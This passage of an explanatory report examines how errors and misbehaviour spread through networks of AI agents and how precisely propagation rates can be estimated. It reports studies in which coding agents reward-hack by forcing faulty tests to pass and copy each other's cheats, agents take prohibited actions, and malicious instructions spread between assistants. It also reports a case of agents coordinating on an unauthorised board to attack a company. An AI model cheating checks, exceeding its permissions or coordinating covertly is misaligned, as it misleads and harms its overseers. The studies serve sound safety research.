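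Under the formula, no agent can become more reliable by consulting another, because $h_i$ is never lower than $\pi_i$, whatever the transmission probabilities. Yet companies often connect agents so that one can correct another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses an alternative model with separate rates for adopting errors and recovering from them, which is more realistic for a system with a checker.

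HalluProp's formula also overestimates errors when agents form a loop. Suppose two agents send messages to each other, with the same 5% chance of making an error and 50% chance of passing one on as before. If each agent makes its own error at most once and each link gets one chance to pass an error on, each agent is wrong 7.4% of the time. The formula gives 9.0% after three passes because it counts an agent's own error again when it comes back from the other agent.

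### What the tests found

Lin and colleagues tested HalluProp on 500 general knowledge questions, 500 competition mathematics questions and 500 medical exam questions. They used groups of three to seven agents and four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The agents exchanged messages for three rounds. Some had clear roles, while others had vague or misleading ones.

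HalluProp's main score, AUROC, averaged 84.6%. If one wrong agent and one right agent were picked at random, HalluProp would give the wrong one the higher risk about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores ranged from 74.5% to 91.5%, and medical questions were the hardest for every model. The agent HalluProp ranked as riskiest was wrong 83.9% of the time.

The links mattered for this result. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score fell from 84.8% to 66.9% when Lin and colleagues set all transmission probabilities to zero. It fell to 61.2% when they replaced the estimate of each agent's own errors with a simple measure of how similar the role and the question were.

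They also used the ranking to intervene on the riskiest agent. Telling it to be cautious and check facts gave an average accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 63.5% for the best of four rival methods. Cutting its outgoing links gave 63.6%. The comparison had no baseline without intervention, so it does not show how much either intervention improved accuracy.

These results support using HalluProp to decide which agent to inspect first, but not to estimate how often a system will fail. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would stay the same if HalluProp halved every probability. Even after the best intervention, the agents were wrong about a third of the time, so the tests are weak evidence about systems where errors are rare. The misleading roles may also have made risky agents easier to spot than they would be in a well-designed system. All the agents in a group answered the same question,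 whereas a researcher and a payer do different jobs.

### Agents that share a model

HalluProp's formula multiplies probabilities as if each agent's own errors were independent. Agents that run on the same underlying model may fail on the same tasks. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple way to represent this, in which all agents share one outcome in a fixed share of cases and err independently in the rest. Applied to the three-agent chain, it gives:

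| Share of cases with a common outcome | Last agent wrong | All three agents wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If the agents share errors, assuming independence overstates the risk that the last agent is wrong and understates the risk that all three are wrong. Understating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a company that relies on agents to check each other.

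Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether agents fail independently, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, one failed on 39.4% of tasks and the other on 37.2%. Independent agents with those failure rates would both fail on 14.6% of tasks, but these agents both failed on 36.3%. Someone who assumed independence and relied on the second agent as a backup would expect it to prevent more than half of the first agent's failures, but it prevented less than a tenth.

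Part of this could be transmission, since the second agent received the first one's work. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found the pattern among agents that never read each other's output, which points to shared weaknesses. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association. Whether that model came from the same company or another one made no clear difference.

HalluProp's training does not solve this problem. The model could learn each agent's overall risk correctly but attribute to the links some errors that come from a shared weakness. Cutting a link would then help less than HalluProp predicts. When criticising a rival method, Lin and colleagues point out that a checker on the same model is just as prone to reasoning errors, but their own formula still assumes independence.

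Using different models is only a partial remedy. A study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, cited in the 2026 framework, found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents that searched for the invented contact list also came from different companies. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even diverse agents can fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. For example, using a different model for the checker will not help if it reads the same incorrect price list as the researcher.

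Adding more agents has limited value for the same reason. A formula in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) implies that ten equally accurate agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent agents, and that adding more such agents can never raise that figure to two.

### What a company can measure

The 2025 report covers agents within one company, which can collect most of the necessary data itself by logging each agent's actions, messages, file changes, plans and progress. The 2026 framework adds systems in which several organisations follow shared rules, and open environments with no common authority. The table applies this distinction to the quantities a contagion model needs.

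| Quantity | Among the company's own agents | When another company's agent is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Own error | Test each agent on tasks with known answers | Check the outputs it sends |
| Links | Log messages, tool calls and file changes | Log only the company's side of each exchange |
| Transmission probability | Plant errors and see which agents adopt them | Requires joint tests |
| Exposure | Read permissions and spending limits | Read the contract, which may not reveal whom the other company relies on |
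| Shared models | List the model behind each agent | Unknown unless the other company discloses it |
| Loss | Use accounts, outage records and data logs | The other company's losses stay in its own records |

Even within one company, logs need interpretation, because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Companies can use another AI model to search long conversations for misunderstandings, but the 2025 report advises testing the model's judgements against people's, and repeating the test whenever the system changes.

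A company can measure transmission by running the same task with and without a planted error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares what each agent receives and produces in two such runs. Its scores measure how much the content changes, not failure probabilities, so they can't be used directly in HalluProp's formula. A single probability per link may also be too simple. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's response to a message depended on how many contacts the agent had and how many of them had shared the message.

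Simulated failure rates may not match those in real use. The 2025 report suggests multiplying a simulated rate by a "safety factor" that reflects confidence in the simulation. With a factor of 3, a simulated rate of 2% becomes 6%. This is a sensible precaution for deciding whether to run a small pilot, but the 6% is no more precise than the judgement used to choose the factor.

Better internal logging cannot fill the gaps in the record that arise between companies. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on the wrong order, each company may hold only half of the record. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents and a common log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its account but does not prove the account is true. In open environments, a company may not even know that it is dealing with an agent. For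 example, when customers start sending their own agents to a customer service system built for people, that system becomes part of a larger network.

There is also little experience to learn from so far. In consultations for the 2026 framework, companies rarely reported connecting agents across different business functions. Public databases mostly record incidents that caused visible harm, and companies have reputational reasons not to disclose smaller failures. A model calibrated on public incidents would therefore miss many errors that a checker caught or that stopped after one link, and probably overestimate how often errors spread.

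## How precisely can failure cascades among AI agents be estimated?

Researchers can plant the same error in a group of AI agents a thousand times and count how often it spreads, an experiment they can't run on real banks. This can give a precise propagation rate for one model with one set of instructions. But rewriting a single sentence of those instructions can change the rate greatly, so the estimate is rarely as precise for agents outside the test.

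### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how cheating spreads between agents that write programs. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of the 17 experiments, which involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

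One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each network had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 agents that acted freely. Every agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

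This is good evidence that cheating spreads, but 44% is not the transmission probability per link, because an agent with a cheating neighbour may have had several. If each such agent had two cheating neighbours that influenced it independently, a transmission probability of 25% per link would produce the 44%. With three, the probability would be 18%.

Exposure to cheating neighbours was also not random, because Vaid planted the first cheater but the agents' own behaviour determined where later cheats appeared. Suppose agent A cheats, its neighbour B copies it, and A then cheats again. The comparison counts A's second cheat as if B had influenced A.

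Seeing honest neighbours fail can also cause agents to cheat. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so agents could see these failures. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. This effect probably matters in the networks too. The planted cheater's six neighbours make up only about 3% of the free agents, yet 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after its cheat. Most of these cheaters could not see the planted cheat, so they could not have copied it.

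Vaid's smaller experiments isolate the effect of a teammate's cheat much better, because Vaid planted the whole record that each agent saw. In one of them, the record contained between zero and three cheats that an automated check had accepted, with 78 agents in each group. If $p_0$ is the share that cheated with no cheat in view and $p_1$ the share with one, the transmission probability is

$$t=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

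This is HalluProp's formula for a single link, rearranged.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Transmission probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 49% |

With groups of this size, the figure for GPT-5.6 Terra could be from about 33% to 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so its chance of cheating is below 3.5% with 95% confidence. The differences between models are therefore much larger than the sampling error for any one model.

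The figures can also differ between experiments on the same model. In one experiment, 61 of 80 GPT-5.6 Luna agents (76%) cheated when they saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. In the network experiment, each agent also had six neighbours and saw unlabelled work, but only 44% cheated. The gap could be due to the different problem sets or to the warnings that honest agents posted in some of the networks.

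The choice of problem mattered most. The networks used two programming problems, and on one of them all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Thousands of agents therefore give a precise estimate of the rate on the other problem, but with only two problems there is very little information about how the rate varies between tasks.

### A threshold for errors

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapted a model of epidemics to follow one false claim through a network. At any time, an agent has not met the claim, has received it without repeating it, is repeating it as true, or has rejected it. If all agents are alike and each has $k$ links, the propagation rate at the start is

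$$R=q\,\tau\,k$$

Here $q$ is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it, and $\tau$ is the average number of times an agent sends the claim over each link before someone corrects it. The threshold is $R = 1$, as it is for line outages on a power grid.

Links also make agents more accurate, because an agent can compare more answers. In an example by Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own. When an agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, it needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With $\tau$ at 0.12, the table shows how many links per agent keep accuracy at 90% and $R$ below 1.

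| Chance of adopting the claim | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | None |

The accuracy requirement assumes independent errors, so the usable range would be narrower or empty for agents on the same model.

The formula also assumes that every new link carries additional messages. If each sender instead divides a fixed number $b$ of messages among its neighbours, the rate is $R=qb$, however many links there are. Similarly, in bank networks, new links were more dangerous if they added lending than if they divided existing loans. The right version for AI agents depends on how they communicate. An agent that negotiates with one partner at a time has a roughly fixed number of messages to divide, but an error in a shared file reaches every reader in full.

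Even an exact value of $R$ does not determine the risk of a large cascade. Niu and colleagues simulated 500 cascades for each setting and counted a cascade as an outbreak if at least seven of the 32 agents repeated the claim. Without a fixed budget, the probability of an outbreak rose from 4.6% at an $R$ of 0.64 to 19.6% at an $R$ of 1.2, with no sharp jump at 1. With a fixed budget and an $R$ of 1.2, the probability ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of links.

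They then ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's Grok 4.3, giving one agent a false answer to a fictional question and connecting the agents in three ways. They measured how many neighbours adopted the answer directly in all 36 tasks, and continued 12 of the tasks until the cascade ended.

| Links per agent | Agents that adopted the error directly (36 tasks) | Share of the other five that ever adopted it (12 tasks) |
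|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

These numbers follow from the design. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the false report's was 80%. Two of the six private sources were less reliable than the false report, and the model chose the source with the higher stated reliability in all 420 decisions. A third of the exposed agents therefore adopted the error, and a third of 2, 4 and 5 gives the middle column. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not estimate how readily agents adopt errors without such a rule.

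The experiment still illustrates why, in a small group, a rate above 1 at the start of a cascade is a poor guide to its final size. With five links, the planted error caused 1.67 others on average and then stopped, because every agent that could adopt it already had.

### Rankings carry over better than sizes

The shape of a network more clearly affects which positions in it are dangerous than how dangerous they are. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that try to agree on one of two words. To make this affordable, they used response probabilities from four older models, including GPT-4o, instead of running the models live. They took populations of 10,000 that had already agreed on one word, added agents that always insisted on the other, and measured how many it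 took to overturn the convention.

In the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3% of the population if these agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they held the least connected ones. This order held in every condition, but the thresholds were much less stable. In the same network with random positions, the median ranged from 0.1% to 37%, depending on the model and on which word the population had agreed on. For most models, populations in which every agent could talk to every other were harder to overturn than those in sparser networks, so a test without a realistic network can make agents look too robust.

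Yu and colleagues found a similar difference between predicting rankings and predicting sizes when they used measurements of single agents to predict how far errors would change a group's final answer. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings averaged 0.84 across three models. Across ten subject areas, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, but the average error in the predicted size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking 100 measurements per agent instead of 5 narrowed the spread of the estimates to about a fifth, roughly as statistical theory predicts. The remaining errors in size therefore probably come from simplifications in the predictive model, which more measurements would not remove.

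The estimates also depend on which equation a researcher fits. *From Spark to Fire* compares two equations for how agents adopt errors. In a network that passes work through layers, one equation's fitting error (the mean squared gap between curve and data) was 95% lower than the other's. When fitted to layered networks, the worse equation often gave a transmission rate at the highest value the researchers allowed and a recovery rate of zero. A transmission rate taken from such a fit would be an artefact of the equation.

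A transmission rate measured over one link may not hold over several. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead agents to pass them on. If each contact transmits an idea with probability $p$, the idea tends to spread when agents meet more than $1/p$ others. But in teams of six coding agents, ideas that spread well when the first agent could message everyone spread much less when they had to pass through an intermediary. In longer chains, some ideas kept spreading after their original content had largely disappeared. A company that only counted agents still spreading such an idea would overestimate how many still held the harmful belief.

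Some experiments are also small. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a history of another agent's unsafe work and asked them to continue. Across four models, the agents took a prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. Each figure comes from a single attempt at each of 20 scenarios, so 40% is compatible with anything from 22% to 61%. At 40%, the propagation rate would exceed 1 if each affected agent passed its work to more than 2.5 others before someone corrected it. That threshold would be 4.5 others at 22% and 1.6 at 61%. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many others a real agent passes its work to.

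### How many failures would it take?

To estimate $R$, a researcher can observe $n$ failures and count how many further failures each one directly causes. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their average, and a 95% margin of error of $m$ requires

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,R}{m^2}$$

Estimating an $R$ of 0.90 to within 0.05 takes about 1,400 failures. The estimate of the average cascade, $1/(1-R)$, would then be 10 failures, but the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 to 20. Narrowing that range to between 9 and 11 would take a margin of 0.01 and almost 35,000 failures.

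A low $R$ requires much less data. If 50 planted errors caused 15 further ones, $R$ would be about 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.49. That interval implies an average cascade of 1.2 to 2 failures, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Experiments with agents can supply these numbers. The 420 decisions in the Grok experiment used about 427,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 1,000 per decision. If each of 1,400 planted errors reached five agents, the experiment would need 7,000 decisions and about 7 million tokens. Long tasks with many tools would use far more tokens, but researchers could still collect 1,400 failures much faster than seven UK banks could produce the centuries of data needed to test their default rates.

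The Poisson assumption is often too optimistic, because a few agents may do most of the spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports how malicious instructions spread in 12 simulated groups of 30 assistants. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the instructions to nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. When counts are this uneven, their variance is closer to

$$R+\frac{R^2}{\kappa}$$

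where a smaller $\kappa$ means more uneven spread. With the pooled estimate of 0.79, the requirement rises from 1,400 failures to about 3,000. With the 0.37 found for one of the four models, it rises to about 4,700.

The same experiment shows how much a single case can change an estimate from a small sample. For that model, the early propagation rate was 2.12, based on 25 affected assistants. One of them had infected 19 others, and without it the rate would have been about 1.4.

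Failures in the same run can also share causes. Suppose the 1,400 failures come from 14 runs of 100 each, and the counts within a run have a correlation of just 0.05. They provide as much information as about 235 independent failures. The margin of error grows from 0.05 to 0.12, so $R$ could be anything from 0.78 to slightly above 1, and the average cascade could be under five failures or have no limit. Many separate runs with different tasks would therefore give a more precise estimate than a few large networks.

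### Why a precise estimate may not last

The main weakness of these measurements is that the system they measure changes easily. Vaid told single agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent cheat. In a team with an empty record, where agents were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Warnings can reduce spread just as sharply. In the experiment where one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, the number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 with two warnings. If each agent's work reached two others, one warning would lower the propagation rate from about 1.5 to 0.3. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a brief warning in agents' instructions almost stopped the spread. But timing matters, because 82% of Vaid's agents still cheated when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat.

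Updating the model can have an equally large effect, and the ranking of models may change too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies also used different tasks. A company that changes its model therefore needs a new measurement, whichever developer it chooses.

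New tools and settings can create links between agents that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues tested a common setup for evaluating coding agents, in which each agent runs in its own container, a partly isolated environment. With the default network settings, one container could read a file from another. Anyone who estimated a propagation rate by assuming the agents were isolated would have missed this route.

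Errors that reach every agent at once are a different problem because they do not need to spread. Yu and colleagues gave groups of agents false information either through the input they all shared or through one agent. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the false information was in the shared input, and by 2 to 4 points when it came through one agent. In those groups, even a perfect estimate of how one agent's error spreads would have covered only the smaller loss of accuracy.

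### What is plausible in each setting

| Setting | Plausible answer | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed company pipeline | A propagation rate with a margin of error, for one version of the system | Randomly planted errors, logs of what each agent read, and new tests after each change |
| Shared platform | A range for the rate, a ranking of accounts or files to check, and the direction of a rule's effect | Records of who saw what, the model behind each agent, and randomised changes to what agents see |
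| Open internet | The direction of some effects and a list of dangerous conditions | Agent identities, reading records from many sites, and reports of errors that stopped early |

Within one company, an experiment is often most useful for comparing two designs. The difference between 61 and 12 cheaters out of 80 is large enough to justify posting the warning, even if the exact rates would be different next month. A company that wants to predict the number of failures also needs to know how often errors arise in normal work, which a test with planted errors does not measure. Engineers can sometimes avoid such tests in simpler systems. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives exact formulas for the risk that robots fail to agree on a meeting time. This is possible because the paper specifies how each robot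 responds, the communication delay and the random noise. Nobody has equations like these for how a language model responds to a message.

The operator of a shared platform can see most of the messages but does not control the agents. Their owners can change models and instructions at any time, so a single rate would quickly go out of date and would hide large differences. The operator could still isolate a post's effect by delaying the post for a random half of the agents that would normally see it, then comparing the two halves. The 44% and 2% in the cheating networks do not isolate an effect in this way. A ranking would also help an operator with limited staff. In the simulated groups of assistants, the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, so the operator could check the most widely read files first.

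On the open internet, researchers usually see what agents post but not what they read. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) describes a method for tracing spread on the agent network Moltbook. The method groups posts by different agents that share a phrase of at least two words and treats the earliest post as the source. Agents trained on similar text could easily use the same two words without reading each other's posts, so this method can find cascades where nothing spread. Even good records of past cascades might be of little use for predicting the next large one, because cascade sizes vary widely when the propagation rate is close to 1, as *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) points out.

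The same ambiguity arises in a much better documented case. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation that Wu and colleagues cite. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wu and colleagues say that one cannot infer how the agents first found the board from the fact that they converged on it. They may have told each other through a hidden channel, received the same inputs or discovered it independently. Dividing 700 by the number of agents that started the attack would therefore not give a propagation rate, even if investigators knew that number.
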